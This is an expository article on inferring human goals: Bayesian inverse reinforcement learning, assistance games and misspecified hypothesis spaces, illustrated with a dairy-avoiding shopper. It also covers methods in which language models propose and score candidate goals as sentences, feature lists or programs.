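# Using language models to propose and score hypotheses about human goals

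## Inferring goals from a fixed list of possible rewards

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do and say. The problem comes up whenever a machine acts on someone's behalf with only indirect evidence of their goal, such as when a robot carries a cup across a kitchen, a shopping assistant fills a basket, or a program writes code to a loose brief. Computer scientists have worked on this since the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns every situation a number for how good it is, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

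Any method for inferring goals needs a hypothesis space, the set of goals the machine can consider. Usually someone fixes that set before the interaction starts, and if the person's real goal is missing from it, the machine can't infer that goal however long it observes them. More recent methods use a language model for part of this work, having it write candidate goals in ordinary words during the interaction. These methods keep most of the older design and can only be understood in relation to it.

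### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticized inverse reinforcement learning on two grounds. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up with getting coffee for itself as its objective, when its objective should be for the person to do well by their own standards. Second, the standard method assumes that the person acts efficiently, as an expert would with nobody watching, which rules out teaching. Someone teaching a robot about coffee will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

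They treated the person and the machine as players in one game, which later work calls an assistance game. The game has world states $s$, actions $a^H$ for the person and $a^R$ for the machine, and a rule for how the state changes once both have acted. It also has a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the member of $\Theta$ that determines what the person wants. The game begins by drawing the starting state and $\theta$ from a distribution $P_0$ that both players know. Only the person sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The person need not be able to state $\theta$. In the cooking example of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person wants a particular meal but cannot tell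 the robot which, because people often have trouble spelling out what they want.

Because the person and the machine receive the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, even though the rules mention neither aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains about 4 on the robot's items by sending a clearer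 signal.

The same paper proves that the machine doesn't need to keep the history of play, because some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its probability for each member of $\Theta$. This is why so much of the literature concerns how to represent and update beliefs about goals. However, someone has to supply $\Theta$ and $P_0$. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objected that the game only replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. The exchange still seems worth making, since a prior can spread probability over several reward functions instead of committing to one, but it gives no probability to any reward function left out of $\Theta$.

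### Bayes' rule and the noisy chooser

Suppose the person makes a choice $c$. The machine revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the belief in a goal before seeing the evidence. The likelihood $P(c \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person with that goal would choose $c$. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief after seeing the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir applied the rule to reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which gave them a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods had picked a single one. When there are several choices, the machine multiplies their likelihoods, assuming the choices are independent given the goal.

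Bayes' rule leaves the likelihood open. To fill it in, one needs a model of how people choose, and the standard model assumes that people tend to take the better option without always managing it. If $C$ is the set of options and $R(c;\theta)$ the reward of option $c$ to a person with goal $\theta$, then

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(c;\theta))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, R(c';\theta))}$$

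This is the Boltzmann choice model, and $\beta$ is its rationality parameter, a number for how reliably the person chooses the better option. With two options one unit of reward apart, $\beta = 0$ makes the choice a coin toss, $\beta = 1$ gives the better option 73% of the time, and $\beta = 5$ gives it more than 99% of the time. (Some papers use the inverse, so that a high number means a more random person.)

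*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula from shopping baskets to almost every kind of human feedback. It treats feedback as a choice among options, once the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for have been specified. A person who hits the off switch, for example, could have done nothing. Hitting the switch stands for the robot freezing where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot finishing what it had begun, so the person's choice is a comparison between those two behaviours. Instructions work in the same way. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still could have said "Stand still", so the instruction suggests that they wanted something else.

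Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by supposing we know only that people's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The formula is then the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds no further assumptions, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. This is a reasonable argument for using the formula as a default, but a weaker one for the claim that people really choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that marketing researchers commonly use a different model, in which people maximise a utility perturbed by random shocks. It argues that inferring values accurately requires a richer account of human limits than assuming people choose either perfectly or with random noise.

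Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as a fixed number, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives 1 as the usual implicit value. Choices alone cannot determine $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, by theory and experiment, that overestimating people's reliability is particularly harmful to the inference.

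### Weighted sums of features

What goes into $\Theta$? The usual answer is a parametric reward space. A designer picks a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, each a measurement of the situation, and takes the reward to be their weighted sum:

$$R(s;\theta) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(s)$$

The parameter $\theta$ is now a short list of weights, and inferring a goal means estimating them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used three features for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. A person who worries about spills gives a heavy weight to the laptop feature, and one who worries about breakages gives a heavy weight to the table feature.

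Working this way lets designers infer a goal from little data, because they have only a few weights to estimate. When the reward is a weighted sum and the person chooses without error, each comparison between two behaviours rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. Restricting the possible rewards also makes the computation easier. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over everything the person might have done, which for a robot arm means every possible path, and the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over every possible goal. Even with three features, Bobu and colleagues could compute neither sum exactly, so they used a sample of 1,500 paths for the first and a coarse grid of weights for the second. They write that a parametric form makes inference tractable but limits what the machine can express.

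### A shopper who avoids dairy

Take a shopper with a dairy allergy who has never mentioned it. The shopping assistant has two candidate goals, "wants the cheapest" and "wants the healthiest", and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The shopper buys oat milk. Oat milk costs more than cow's milk, so a bargain hunter would buy it with probability 0.1, while a health-minded shopper would buy it with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule gives

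$$P(\text{healthiest} \mid \text{oat milk}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

After a second carton, the probability is $0.36/(0.36 + 0.01)$, or 0.97. The assistant is now close to certain of one goal, even though both are false, so it may well add a tub of low-fat yoghurt next week.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 would have given the same 0.86, even though such low probabilities should suggest that neither goal explains the purchase. The denominator makes the posterior probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, so those goals receive all the belief even if none of them is right. Bobu and colleagues make the general point that even methods that carefully track uncertainty infer which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is.

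Allowing every mixture of thrift and health does not help either, because the assistant would still settle on some mixture that favours oat milk and permits yoghurt. Raising $\beta$, which means assuming the shopper is more reliable, makes the assistant settle faster on a goal the shopper does not have. Suppose the shelf holds only oat milk and cow's milk and the two likelihoods come from the Boltzmann formula. Doubling $\beta$ changes the likelihoods from 0.1 and 0.6 to roughly 0.01 and 0.69, and one carton then raises the belief in "healthiest" to 0.98. Halving $\beta$ instead gives 0.25 and 0.55, and the belief rises only to 0.69.

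Something similar happened when Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm to a table while keeping its cup away from their bodies. Distance from the person was not among the three features the method could use. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop. Given one such path, the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. It had been designed to detect when no hypothesis fits, so an ordinary learner would probably have done no better. Its confidence fell when it was given all 12 demonstrations, because other people's paths took no account of the laptop. Varied evidence can expose this kind of coincidence, but our shopper's second carton of oat milk adds no variety.

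When the list of possible rewards omits the person's true goal, a machine that infers goals can leave them worse off than one that simply obeys. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that infers a person's weights from their orders and then does what those weights recommend, even against the latest order. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it could achieve less reward than an obedient robot. When its model had extra, irrelevant features, it still did better than the obedient robot and in the long run did as well as possible. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real households. The reason for the difference still applies there, because a model with extra features can represent the true goal by giving the irrelevant ones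 zero weight, while a model with missing features may be unable to represent it.

### A language model as a source of goals

So a designer should err towards too many features. The difficulty is thinking of them. A shopper may buy oat milk because of an allergy, a vegan guest, a recipe or a dislike of the taste of cow's milk, and the reasons for buying the next product on the shelf will be different.

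A pretrained language model seems able to suggest goals that are missing from a fixed list. It is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. "Pretrained" means that this training was done beforehand and not for any particular task. Given an opening passage, the model produces a probability for each possible continuation, and it writes text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Much of the training text consists of people explaining why they and others do things, so a prompt that describes two cartons of oat milk and asks for possible reasons is quite likely to produce "avoids dairy", even though no designer put dairy on a list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) build an assistant along these lines in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. It is designed for an assistance game whose set of goals can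 grow, and their grocery example includes the goal "no dairy".

Adding the goal to the list lets the assistant infer it, even from a low prior. Suppose a shopper who avoids dairy buys oat milk with probability 0.95, and the assistant gives that goal a prior of 0.05 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. "Avoids dairy" then becomes more probable than "wants the healthiest" at the fifth carton. Leaving the goal off the list is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, so no number of cartons would make it more probable.

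For this to work, a goal must have a form that the machine can store, such as a sentence, a list of features or a short program. There must also be a way to ground it, which means deciding whether a particular tub of yoghurt fits "avoids dairy", for example. The language model has to propose candidate goals, and the assistant has to score each one against what the shopper says and does. The assistant should also be able to ask questions such as "Is there anything you can't eat?", which would settle the matter in one turn instead of after five cartons.

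Two questions remain open. The first is coverage, meaning whether the list includes the true goal or a close paraphrase of it. A language model's fluency doesn't show that it does. The second is whose assumptions the numbers reflect. Somebody chose the 0.05 and the 0.95 above. When a language model supplies such numbers, they come from its training, and the shopper may be nothing like the people who wrote the training text.

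## How a sentence, a feature list or a program can stand for a goal

Suppose the shopper with the allergy now tells the assistant, "No dairy, for twelve people." The assistant could store those words unchanged. It could have a language model turn them into a list of features, such as "contains dairy" and "number of portions", with a numerical weight on each. Or it could have the model write a short program that takes a basket and returns a number. All three forms can hold goals that no designer anticipated. They differ in how the assistant uses the stored goal to judge a basket, and in which goals they leave out.

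### Grounding as a map

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, write grounding, the step from words to a judgement of particular actions, as a map. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of texts and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of actions. The map takes each text to a reward function:

$$\eta \mapsto r_\eta, \qquad r_\eta : \mathcal{A} \to [0,1]$$

Here $\eta$ is a text from $\mathcal{H}$, such as "the user enjoys fantasy movies produced in the 21st century", and $r_\eta(a)$ is how good action $a$ would be if that text were true. Xu and colleagues present this as a generalization of the weighted sum of features, in which the machine is given the features and looks for the weights $\theta$. In their version, it is given the map from $\eta$ to $r_\eta$ and looks for $\eta$.

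They also let $\eta$ be code, or an array of numbers with instructions for decoding it, so the definition covers all three ways of storing a goal. Computing a score from a feature list takes only multiplication and addition, while a program needs a computer to run it. For a sentence, Xu and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge that receives the hypothesis and a possible action and returns a number.

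One of their examples comes from the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares of a grid to find hidden ships. The hypothesis was that a two-cell ship might lie near square A5. Given that text, the judge scored firing at A5 as 1.0, at E5 as 0.3 and at E2 as 0.1. The ships in this version take up five, four and three cells, so the hypothesis was false. The scores were still appropriate, because grounding only concerns what would be good if the hypothesis were true.

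### When the true goal has to be in the space

To find out which hypotheses are true, Xu and colleagues add a verifier, which returns a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 when the feedback $o$ that followed action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$. Their algorithm, HELiX, receives no rewards, only feedback in words. After each turn it discards every hypothesis whose average loss is well above the lowest. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them.

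The main theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost over $T$ turns compared with always taking the best action. Up to logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

where $N$ counts the hypotheses that differ by more than a small tolerance. The quantity $d$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one could still hold a surprise about the reward after the feedback on those before it. Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero.

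This theorem assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true hypothesis. So does the supporting result that HELiX, with high probability, never discards the true hypothesis. Some of the paper's other results hold without that assumption, but we learn less from them about the person. For example, any action that the remaining hypotheses agree on is optimal under each of them. If the only hypotheses are "wants the cheapest" and "wants the healthiest", a low-fat yoghurt on special offer could rank first under both, and HELiX would buy it even if the shopper wanted something else. A complaint from the shopper would not eliminate both hypotheses. HELiX compares each hypothesis with the one that fits best, so at least one always remains, however badly it fits. Bayes' rule has the same weakness when the list of hypotheses is fixed.

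Errors in the map also raise the bound on regret. If the judge's scores can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the bound rises by an amount proportional to $\delta T$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the extra loss can reach 0.1 per turn, and it does not shrink with experience because nothing in the procedure corrects the judge.

The theoretical version of HELiX starts from the whole of $\mathcal{H}$, which no computer could list. The working version instead asks a language model for three hypotheses at each turn. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96% of the steps. This result is encouraging for Battleship, where the rules restrict which hypotheses could be true. No such rules restrict a shopper's reasons, and Xu and colleagues consider it uncertain how well existing models can propose plausible hypotheses from a history of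 interaction.

### Features that a language model names

A feature list uses a weighted sum, as in the parametric reward space, but a language model writes the features. For our shopper, the assistant might store "contains dairy", "portions" and "price", with a weight for each. OPEN, a system that learns preferences by asking questions, uses a language model to name the features and then estimates the weights from people's answers.

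Each added feature makes the space of possible goals much larger. *Masked IRL* (2025) simulates people who care about how a robot arm carries a mug. It uses five features: the distance from the table, the person, the person's face and a laptop, and the angle of the mug. Each feature can have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, or 242 without the one in which every weight is zero. A sixth feature would increase the 242 to 728. The designers chose the features, so the experiment does not show whether a language model would have proposed distance from the laptop as a feature.

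A weighted sum represents both halves of the shopper's request poorly. "For twelve people" means that more food is better up to twelve portions and wasteful after that, but a weight on "portions" always favours more food or always favours less. A language model could avoid this by defining the feature as "distance from twelve portions". "No dairy" is a prohibition, but a weight can only penalise dairy. If including dairy loses five points and every pound saved earns one, the assistant will buy cheese when doing so saves six pounds. With a heavier penalty, a large enough discount would still lead the assistant to buy it.

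Fixed weights also assume that the person cares about the same things to the same degree on every occasion. A description of someone who watches prices on a weekday but ignores them before a party would need either two lists or a feature for parties. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an idealized alternative, where the relevant qualities and their weights both depend on the case.

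The features also need a way to be measured. *Masked IRL* can compute its distances from the position of the arm. But if a language model names "healthy" as a feature, something has to score how healthy a lasagne is, probably another language model.

### Goals as programs

A program can express the conditions and limits that a weighted sum cannot. The shopper's request might become:

```python
def reward(basket):
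    if any(item.contains_dairy for item in basket):
        return 0.0
    portions = sum(item.portions for item in basket)
    return min(portions / 12, 1.0)
```

The program gives twelve portions of dairy-free pasta a score of 1.0 and six portions a score of 0.5, and one pot of yoghurt reduces the whole basket's score to zero, regardless of price. Running the program twice gives the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with a language-model judge, and a person can read the code and object to it. However, the program depends on the shop's data, so it will miss the dairy in milk powder if the database doesn't list it as dairy.

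Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, recover programs of this kind from behaviour alone, with no description of the task. A language model receives some trajectories from an expert, meaning records of the states the expert passed through, and some from an agent acting at random. It writes a first set of reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search then improves them:

1. Compute the fitness of each program, which is high if the program gives high values to expert states and low values to the rest.
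2. Draw programs at random, favouring the fitter ones. For each, show the language model the code, some states that the program scored badly and the values it gave them, and have the model rewrite the code.
3. Keep the fittest of the old and new programs, and repeat.
4. Train an agent on the best program, add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, and search again.

The fitness of a program $r$ is

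$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

One can read $D_r(s)$ as the program's estimate of the probability that state $s$ came from the expert, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learning agent would take the recorded action.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small mazes with doors and objects; on four walking or hopping bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator; and on tasks in an Android phone's clock app. They used the fourth step only in MuJoCo. They compared GRACE with an agent trained on the true reward by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with GAIL and AIRL, which train neural networks to tell expert behaviour from the learner's.

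In BabyAI, eight expert trajectories were enough for the programs to rank expert states above negative ones without error, including on trajectories not used in the search. GAIL received 2,000 trajectories per task. The table shows the success rate on some of the tasks after training on each reward.

| BabyAI task | PPO on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
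| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Place between (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks, one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Sapora and colleagues wrote the tasks marked as new themselves, so that the language model could not have seen solutions online. On "Open matching door", an agent trained on a program that ranked the recorded states perfectly succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. Evidently, a program can separate good recorded states from bad ones without being a reward that is safe to optimize. We can learn little from "Place between", because the agent failed there even with the true reward.

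GRACE had mixed results in MuJoCo. On the four-legged Ant, GRACE with the better of two language models reached a return of 6,085, against 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL with 200 trajectories each. On Humanoid it reached 5,921, against 6,521 for GAIL and 6,512 for AIRL. The paper's statement that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on all tasks is therefore too strong. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model did poorly with the long arrays of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

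These are still impressive results for a reward that people can read. But the BabyAI expert was a program that solves each level optimally, and every level has an exact condition for success. In the Android data, the negative examples came from other applications, so a program could classify many examples correctly just by telling a clock from a calendar. GRACE is good evidence that a language model can recover a goal from nearly perfect behaviour when the goal has a short, exact definition. Our shopper's choices are noisier, and nobody has written down a definition of the shopper's goal.

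### Games that people invent

Goals that people make up for themselves are a harder test of what programs can express. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. A program for that goal would be short, but a designer would probably not think to include the goal on a list.

Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language, adapted from one used to describe planning problems. Each program describes how to play the game and how to score it. An interpreter runs the program on a record of someone playing and returns the score. One game asks the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the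 desk. A weighted sum over single states could not score this game correctly, because the score depends on the order of events.

Davidson and colleagues counted 126 structures in the games. The five most common made up nearly half of all occurrences, but 63 appeared only once, so a list of goals compiled from earlier players would have missed something in many of the later games. The programming language also had gaps. Davidson and colleagues kept extending its grammar as they found games it could not describe, in effect enlarging the hypothesis space by hand.

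They also left out games that needed too much interpretation. *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games* (Todd, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much a language like this can miss. The researchers asked people for goals in the building game Minecraft and required that success be objectively measurable, but they could translate only 100 of the 150 goals they selected. They could not translate "Build a house", for example, because Minecraft has no definition of a house.

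The untranslated third of the goals was probably not a random sample. Other participants rated the translatable goals as less difficult, and they rated goals that involved building as more fun, interesting and creative. If many building goals couldn't be translated for the same reason as "build a house", the programs left out some of the goals that people found most fun. Adding a function `is_house` that calls a language model would make that goal expressible, but the score would then depend on what the model classifies as a house.

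### Whether language can express any goal

If there are finitely many possible actions, a text can express any goal by listing every action with its score, and that list would count as a hypothesis under the definition of Xu and colleagues. But the text may have to be very long. A supermarket's 10,000 products can be divided into wanted and unwanted in $2^{10{,}000}$ ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), almost all of those divisions need a text of at least 640 tokens. Short sentences are useful because people's goals are far more regular than a random division of the products. The claim to test is that a short sentence, of the sort a language model would write, can pick out what a particular person wants.

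Vague words can leave a goal open to several readings. "No dairy" could come from someone with an allergy, a vegan, or someone who dislikes the taste of milk. A biscuit containing a little milk powder is dangerous to the first, unacceptable to the second and fine for the third. The formal definition requires a hypothesis to be complete enough to determine the reward, which "no dairy" is not until a judge fills in the rest from its training. Programs raise the same difficulty. Davidson and colleagues note that a vague description can correspond to several programs, and they don't see an obvious way to write "I want to do well in school" as one. They suggest mapping such a goal to a probability distribution over programs. For the shopper, this would mean keeping all three readings of "no dairy" until a choice of biscuit or an answer to a question distinguishes between them.

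Trade-offs are a different problem, because a clear instruction can still leave out how much each aim matters. "Cheap but healthy" does not tell the assistant how much extra to pay for wholemeal bread. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) deals with a similar instruction, "drive as fast as possible without going off track". A language model proposes weights for a reward with fixed terms, an agent trains on them, and the model revises the weights using a summary of the agent's driving. This loop runs five times. It is a sensible way to correct bad weights, but the corrections depend on the model's own assessment of whether the driving fits the instruction. Two people who gave the same instruction might disagree about how often the car may leave the track for the sake of a faster lap.

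A shopper could supply the numbers by saying "I'd pay up to fifty pence more". Tacit preferences are harder to capture. Someone may reliably choose the tomatoes they will enjoy by looking at them, yet be unable to say what they look for. A language model might propose "ripe but firm", which could be close enough, but it might also miss something that a neural network trained on photographs of the chosen tomatoes would pick up. Sapora and colleagues concede a similar point about code, which they consider worse suited than neural networks to raw inputs such as pixels. A sentence can partly avoid the problem by pointing to examples, as in "tomatoes like last week's", but the judge then has to see last week's tomatoes and notice the right thing about them.

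### Four wordings of one goal

The opposite difficulty is that language offers too many ways to say the same thing. Suppose the evidence supports a belief of 0.6 that the shopper avoids dairy and 0.4 that they want the healthiest food. The language model has written the dairy goal in four ways, and the assistant treats each wording as a separate candidate:

| Candidate goal | Belief |
|---|---|
| Wants the healthiest | 0.40 |
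| Avoids dairy | 0.15 |
| Wants dairy-free food | 0.15 |
| Doesn't eat milk products | 0.15 |
| Needs food without dairy | 0.15 |

An assistant that acts on the most probable candidate will choose "wants the healthiest", even though the dairy goal is more probable, because the dairy goal's probability is split across four wordings. Merging the wordings restores its probability to 0.6, so the assistant chooses the dairy goal instead.

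An assistant could avoid this mistake by scoring each product under every candidate and averaging the scores, weighted by belief. If the four wordings give the same scores, their contributions add up and merging makes no difference. But separate wordings still cause trouble if the assistant keeps only a few candidates to save computation. Keeping the top three leaves "wants the healthiest" at 0.40 and two dairy wordings at 0.15 each. Rescaling these beliefs to sum to one gives the dairy goal a total of 0.43, down from 0.60.

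Paraphrases can also inflate a goal's probability. If the assistant gives each of the five wordings the same prior, the dairy goal starts at 0.8, although there are only two goals and no evidence yet. That probability then depends on how many times the language model happened to rephrase the goal.

To merge wordings, the assistant needs a test for sameness of meaning. Xu and colleagues define the distance between two hypotheses as the largest difference the verifier could ever make between them:

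$$d(\eta, \eta') = \sup_{a,\,o}\, |\ell(a, o, \eta) - \ell(a, o, \eta')|$$

Hypotheses at distance zero are equivalent because no action or feedback could distinguish them. The number $N$ in the regret bound depends on this distance, so adding paraphrases does not make the bound worse.

An assistant can compare two wordings only on a sample of cases, and a language-model judge may give paraphrases slightly different scores, such as 0.90 and 0.88. The assistant therefore has to merge wordings whose scores are close, which risks merging different goals. For example, "avoids dairy" and "is vegan" agree on cow's milk, oat milk and bread. An assistant that tested only those products would merge the two wordings, and if it kept "avoids dairy", it would lose a vegan shopper's real goal. Testing both wordings on a box of eggs would have shown that they differ.

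## How a language model proposes candidate goals

An assistant can compare "avoids dairy" with "is vegan" only if both are on its list of candidate goals. If any sentence can be a goal, nobody can write out the full list in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $4 \times 10^{37}$ strings of eight tokens. Even if only one in a billion billion of them made sense as a goal, there would be far too many to score, and the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them.

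The assistant can't score every possible goal, so it samples a few dozen from some distribution, scores only those, and uses them to approximate the whole space. The result depends heavily on the distribution. Random strings of tokens would be useless, so the assistant samples from a language model that has the evidence in its prompt.

### Proposing, weighting and resampling

Evidence about a shopper arrives bit by bit, so the sample has to change too. Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for this. They keep a limited number of hypotheses, which statisticians call particles, and give each one a weight. The belief in a goal is its share of the total weight. An assistant with ten particles would work like this:

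1. The shopper buys oat milk. The assistant puts the purchase in a prompt and draws ten candidate goals from the language model, some of them probably duplicates.
2. It weights each candidate, mainly by how well the candidate explains the purchase.
3. It resamples, which means drawing ten new particles from the old ten with probability proportional to weight. Poor candidates tend to disappear and good ones get copied. The ten survivors then have equal weights.
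4. The shopper turns down a free yoghurt. The assistant reweights its ten particles by how well they explain the refusal, draws new candidates with both events in the prompt, weights those too, and resamples the enlarged collection back down to ten.

Resampling keeps the assistant from wasting computation on very unlikely goals, but it can only copy goals that are already in the set. If "avoids dairy" was not among the first ten draws, the model has to propose it later. The refused yoghurt makes the model more likely to do so, since the prompt now contains a better clue. A new candidate also has to explain the earlier evidence. Otherwise "has gone off yoghurt" would enter with a high weight, even though it doesn't explain the oat milk.

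### The prior and the proposals

A language model can supply both the prior and the proposals in this procedure. The assistant can get the prior by asking how many shoppers avoid dairy, and the proposals by asking why this shopper might have bought oat milk. The answer to the first question might be 5%, while "avoids dairy" might make up half of the answers to the second. Both figures can be reasonable because the second question already includes the evidence that the shopper bought oat milk.

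The weights have to allow for this. Let $e$ be the evidence and $Q(g \mid e)$ the proposal distribution, the probability that the language model proposes goal $g$ when $e$ is in the prompt. The importance weight of a proposed goal is

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(e \mid g)}{Q(g \mid e)}$$

The numerator is the joint probability of the goal and the evidence, which equals the prior times the likelihood. Dividing by $Q$ gives goals less weight the more often the model proposes them.

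Suppose two goals, A and B, have equal priors, and the evidence has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The correct probability of A given the evidence is then 0.8. Suppose also that the language model proposes each goal with its correct probability, so that 100 draws give 80 copies of A and 20 of B.

| | A | B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Draws times likelihood | 64 | 4 | 0.94 |
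| Draws times importance weight | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |

The draws alone would have given the right answer. Multiplying them by the likelihood counts the evidence twice. A belief of 0.94 would be correct after two independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, but the assistant has only one, the carton of oat milk. As with a doubled $\beta$, it becomes confident too quickly in whichever goal is most probable.

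The assistant could also avoid the error by keeping only one copy of each goal. With one A and one B, each weighted by its prior times its likelihood, the belief in A is again 0.80, because it no longer matters how often the model proposed each goal. This requires the assistant to recognize duplicates, even when they are worded differently.

Many systems leave out the division, often because they cannot compute $Q$, the probability of proposing a given goal. This probability is a sum over all the goal's possible wordings. If the model writes some reasoning before it names a goal, the sum must also cover every line of reasoning that could have led to that goal. Providers of commercial models also don't always return token probabilities.

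*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that omits the correction. The system learns the rules of a text game in which a player grows plants by watering seeds and feeds the plants to animals. One language model reads a batch of recorded moves and writes a set of hypotheses about the game. Another computes how probable the moves are given those hypotheses. The system then accepts or rejects the new set using only the ratio of its likelihood to that of the current set, with a uniform prior.

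This acceptance rule is correct if the proposer is as likely to move from the first set to the second as the reverse. A language model that has just read the data usually won't meet that condition, because it will favour sets that fit. If it proposed A and B in the proportions above whatever the current hypothesis was, the system would spend 94% of its time on A. This probably does little harm in *WorldLLM*, because Levy and colleagues want hypotheses that improve predictions and don't need a calibrated belief in each one. But an assistant that uses its belief to decide whether to check with the shopper needs that belief to be calibrated, and at 0.94 it might not ask.

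### Guessing a word from stacked blocks

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, used sequential Monte Carlo to infer goals and compared the results with people's guesses. They tested their algorithm, open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search (open-ended SIPS), on Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks into a tower and tries to guess the word. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each scenario had between 145 and 807 possibilities.

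After each move, the algorithm proposes a few words that would complete what is on the table. It weights each word by its prior and by how sensible all the moves so far would be for someone spelling it, then divides by the probability of proposing that word. A planning program computes how sensible the moves are, which serves as the likelihood. The algorithm also reweights the words it already had, resamples, and merges identical words by adding their weights. Suppose the blocks already spell "nk" and the player puts an "i" on top. "Pink" is a natural guess. If the player then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" would still complete the tower, but covering the "p" would be an odd move for someone who needed it, so the weight of "pink" drops and resampling will probably remove it.

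Computing the proposal probability was awkward even here, because the proposer first picks a partly built tower at random and then completes it, and several towers could lead to the same word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide by the probability of the word given the tower the program picked, and they show that this gives the right correction on average. The same method might work for a language model that reasons before it names a goal, but the weights would probably vary so much between draws that the assistant would need a very large sample.

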